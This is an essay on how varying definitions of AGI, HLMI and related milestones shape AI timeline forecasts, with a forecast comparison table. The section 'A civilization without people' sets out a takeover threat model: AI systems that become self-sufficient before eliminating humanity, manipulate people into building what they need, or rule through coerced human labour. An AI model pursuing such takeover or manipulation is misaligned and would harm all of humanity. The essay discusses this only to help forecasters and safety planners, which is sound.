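The abbreviation "HLMI" has had at least three meanings, which set very different standards. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013 that defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date was 2040 to 2050. That standard is much lower than a second meaning, doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI stands for "human-level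 machine intelligence" and means being better than humans at every cognitive task. The people who chose to take part in that group's 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030. Of these three definitions, only the AI Futures Project's is limited to cognitive work.

The forecasters differed too. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 people in the philosophers' survey had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. People who attend AGI conferences probably expect AGI sooner than most researchers do. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the two general conferences.

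### Later forecasts and what they assume

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions about general AI. The question about "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a set of computer-based tests, including a conversation in which it passes for human, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The question about the "first general AI system" has a longer and more adversarial conversation test, harder tests of knowledge and programming, and a robotics test in which the system must assemble a model car. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

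About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second, and presumably many had answered both. The four-year gap is therefore better evidence that the definition affects the forecast than most comparisons between surveys are. Some of the gap may reflect expectations about robots rather than intelligence. Both questions also share a weakness of any fixed list of tests, since a laboratory may have a system that could pass but never test it on an old video game.

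In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a far more demanding definition, under which AGI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) chose 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median forecast gave that only an 80 percent chance. Someone who held both median expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so without the assumption they would reach even odds only after 2050.

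The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario AI 2027, forecasts narrower events. One is the "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) counts this as achieved if the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could meet this definition and still have good reason to keep its engineers. Suppose the engineers could do 100 units of work without AI, the AI could do 120 without engineers, and together they could do 300. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it would have an Automated Coder, but firing the engineers would cut its output from 300 units to 120.

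In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. All three dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two further events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much.

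| Event | Criteria | Even-odds date | Forecasters and date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047, then 2042 | AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 |
| Full automation of labor | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116, then 2098 | AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | Volunteers in an open survey, 2025 |
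| Weakly general AI | One system passes a set of tests at a computer | August 2028 | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 |
| First general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including robotic assembly | October 2032 | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 |
| AGI, on the demanding definition | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | A standing panel, spring 2026 |
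| Eight-hour software tasks | AI succeeds 80 percent of the time | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) | The same project, spring 2026 |
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, August 2026, assuming full speed |
| TED-AI | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | None given, but 35–65 percent before 2028 | Lifland and five co-authors, November 2026, assuming no major slowdown |

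The differences between rows in this table can't be attributed to definitions alone, because the people, the year of the forecast and the assumptions usually change along with the event. In the row on software tasks, the people alone made a difference of nine years, since superforecasters and members of the public answered the same question in the same spring. Changing the event also made a large difference within a single group at one time. The panel's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but to meet the demanding definition of AGI only by 2050.

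New evidence can also move a date while the definition stays the same. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because measured progress in coding had been faster than expected. By August, his date was November 2027. The forecasts in November followed a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Lifland had previously expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030.

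People who agree on what event they are forecasting and have read the same report can still disagree about when it will happen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the AI Futures Project's terms but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

### A civilization without people

Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, argues that people should forecast different milestones for different purposes. In early 2026, she proposed one for her own purpose in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with the machinery they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

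The machinery makes this so demanding. Just to stay switched on, the systems would need robots to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build data centers and power stations. Eventually they would run out of some material or source of power and have to invent a substitute. An AI that could answer every question on an exam would still shut down when an electrical transformer failed if it couldn't get the transformer replaced.

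Cotra chose this milestone because it is connected to the most extreme form of AI takeover. An AI system that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would also destroy itself, so to survive it would have to become self-sufficient first. Someone worried about a takeover attempt by a current model can therefore ask what steps the model would take toward self-sufficiency and watch for them.

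The connection doesn't cover every kind of takeover. AI systems might control the world while people still did the physical work for them, willingly or under threat. They might also become self-sufficient by manipulating people into building what they needed. Cotra accepts both points and warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions. We may lose the ability to stop AI systems well before they reach her milestone, when they could do without us.

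Self-sufficiency depends on what people have done with AI as well as on what AI can do. Suppose a system could run every power station, but people still ran them. If everyone died, the system might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. In that case, it would be able to run the stations but would not be self-sufficient. Many forecasters would consider this a flaw in the milestone, because a change in the law or the price of robots could move the date without any change in AI.

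Cotra sees it as an advantage that the milestone depends on deployment. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. A milestone that ignored deployment would hide an important disagreement between her and anyone who expects a delay of thirty years. This is a good argument for using the milestone to forecast danger, but the milestone is less useful to a researcher comparing two models, because a model's abilities don't determine whether it has been reached.

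Ability is hard to separate from deployment even in humans. One participant in an online discussion about the meaning of AGI asked when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but one could also say that people had the ability in the Stone Age and only lacked the right surroundings, or that nobody has it now, since no one could do it alone in a room with a notepad. Definitions of AGI that seem to agree can also differ on how much help a system may get from its surroundings.

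Cotra thought in early 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expected many people who say that AGI is already here to find that forecast crazy, and was pleased that her question would bring out the disagreement. The question has a practical drawback because nobody can run the test. She also expected an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and it isn't clear how easily AI could replace them.

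### Choosing what to count down to

A good event for a forecast should track something people care about, be simple enough for everyone to understand in the same way, and be predictable with available methods. Ideally, it would also depend only on the AI itself. These requirements conflict, and different milestones fail to meet different ones. Self-sufficiency depends on more than the AI. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, is simple but may come too late to be useful. A machine that could do all AI research but couldn't wire a house wouldn't qualify, yet somebody planning safety measures would need to know about that machine years before HLMI.

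The term "transformative AI" has a different problem. It usually means AI that brings about a change as large as the industrial revolution. Suppose one year's AI would take ten years to bring about such a change if nobody improved it, and the next year's AI would take one year. The later system would probably cause the change first, but the earlier one was already capable of it. It is therefore unclear whether the earlier system was transformative, and when transformative AI arrived.

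For people trying to prevent a catastrophe, the most important date may be the point of no return, after which nothing they do can make much difference. They can hardly forecast it directly, so they would have to predict narrower events, such as AI taking over AI research, and then judge how much influence people would keep after each. That influence might also fade over several years, with no single date marking its end.

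Zvi lists six things that people may mean by "timelines": the point of no return, the arrival of a particular ability, a physical effect on the world, the automation of AI research, a visible takeover and the death of everyone. He sees good reasons to care about all of them. A planner may care more about their order and spacing than about any single date. Two years between automated coding and automated research would leave time to test new safeguards, while two months probably wouldn't, whether automated coding arrived in 2027 or 2035.

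Even when a survey asks about a well-chosen event, two people with the same beliefs could give different dates if they interpret the question differently. The survey should specify whether respondents are to assume that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown comes first, whether they are dating an invention or its use, and whether they should report their own impression or the view they hold after considering what other experts think.

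### Replacing "AGI"

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explained in 2026 why "AGI" used to be a more useful term than it is now. People once expected AI to improve evenly, perhaps from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person. A system that reached human level in one respect would have reached it in most others at about the same time. It would have met definitions based on jobs, exams or speed of learning within a short period, so nobody would have needed to choose among them.

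Actual AI systems have turned out to be uneven, so they can meet one definition of AGI years before another. This is why some serious people say that AGI has arrived while others say it is a decade away. Toner compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. Pointing at the cloud gets everyone to look in the right direction when they are far away, but it no longer helps once they are inside. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on an article in The Guardian, attributes a similar view to Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organization SaferAI. He thinks the term made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go, but means less now that they are fairly general.

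Toner suggests replacements for the two things that people usually use "AGI" to say. Some want to say that a sudden change is coming. They should name the event that would cause it and explain why:

- fully automated AI research and development, which could make AI improve very rapidly
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which could dispense with people
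- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

People who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go can talk about "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or use "superintelligence", which roughly means AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways.

Some of these terms are vague in the way "AGI" is. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, or whether adapting to a new job counts the same as adapting to a new country. People disagree about what consciousness is at least as much as about what AGI is. Even "fully automated" research is unclear in borderline cases, such as when a person still spends ten minutes a day approving experiments.

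A small poll from October 2026 suggests that terms about AI research may not work much better in practice. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, another Romanian report, describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. On a broad definition of AGI, 22.3 percent said it already existed. 26.2 percent said the same of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human help, while 35 percent thought it was between three and 25 years away. The sample is too small to support precise figures, but these last two groups probably disagreed about more than the facts, since "helps" and "little" can be interpreted in many ways.

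"Superintelligence" may be the term most at risk of losing its usefulness. "AGI" was useful for about twenty years before AI got too close to it, and "superintelligence", its successor, may not last nearly as long. Toner admits it is also fuzzy, but thinks it is still far enough from current AI to be useful as a rough pointer. One of her readers replied that people were already stretching it as they had stretched "AGI". By November, Zvi was applying it to systems that could automate AI research and treating 2027 as a possible date. In the Cybernews poll, 5.9 percent of the researchers said superintelligence already existed.

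More vivid phrases can also be vague. In the same month, Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might "no longer be in control of our future" within three to twelve months. Another writer asked what this meant, and an OpenAI employee observed that some people used such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Readers could therefore have very different ideas of what Lifland had predicted.

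The AI Futures Project's terms have loosened slightly too. In April the group described TED-AI as "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". In November it described TED-AI as better than those experts at virtually all tasks, and also as AI that could automate all white-collar work. The automation description is looser because merely competent AI might automate most offices without matching the best expert in any of them. These were short summaries of a longer definition, so the group may not have changed its mind, but most readers will see only the summaries.

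This is a problem for eliminativists who hope that specific terms will end the confusion, but the specific terms are still useful. Someone who doubts that AI research is fully automated can ask what the remaining people do and what would happen if they went on holiday. There is no equally obvious question to ask about whether a system is AGI, because people want the answer for so many different reasons. It also helps to state each term's consequence, as Toner wants. If the worry is that AI will improve too fast for anyone to check, ten minutes of daily approval matters only if it slows that improvement.

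Experts can disagree even about a precisely defined event. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, so "AI solves one of them by 2040" is a very clear forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave this an 81 percent chance and another quarter gave it only 30 percent. They disagreed about what AI would do, and later events could show whose estimate was better. If the survey had asked about "AGI by 2040", nobody could have told how much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "AGI".

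### A word for everybody else

Most voters, and government ministers with ten minutes for the subject, won't learn the difference between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher, but they still need some way to talk about where AI is heading. Specialists seem to need one too. The AI Futures Project has a specific name for each of its milestones, but when it charted how its forecasts had changed since the publication of AI 2027, it labeled the event "AGI" and explained that this meant TED-AI.

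Toner thinks the vagueness of "AGI" is sometimes helpful. One example is "AGI-pilled", a slang term for someone who expects AI to become extremely good and extremely important soon. She thinks vagueness helps there because the term describes a general attitude, not a claim about a milestone. Much public discussion is equally general. A politician who wants to warn that AI will advance beyond current chatbots can use either "AGI" or Toner's plain phrase about far more capable AI and lose very little.

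In her newsletter, Cotra suggests a better way to reach the public when the details do matter. She complains that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that people interpret them very differently. "If everybody died, the machines could carry on without us" is as easy to understand as any definition of AGI, and it makes the concern much clearer. Writers therefore don't always have to choose between a simple term for the public and a precise one for experts.

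A general term like "AGI" does the most harm when someone attaches a date to it. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected machines to surpass people at every task by about 2042, or at every occupation by about 2098. If the headline says only "AGI", the editor can choose either date, and readers can't tell that there is another.
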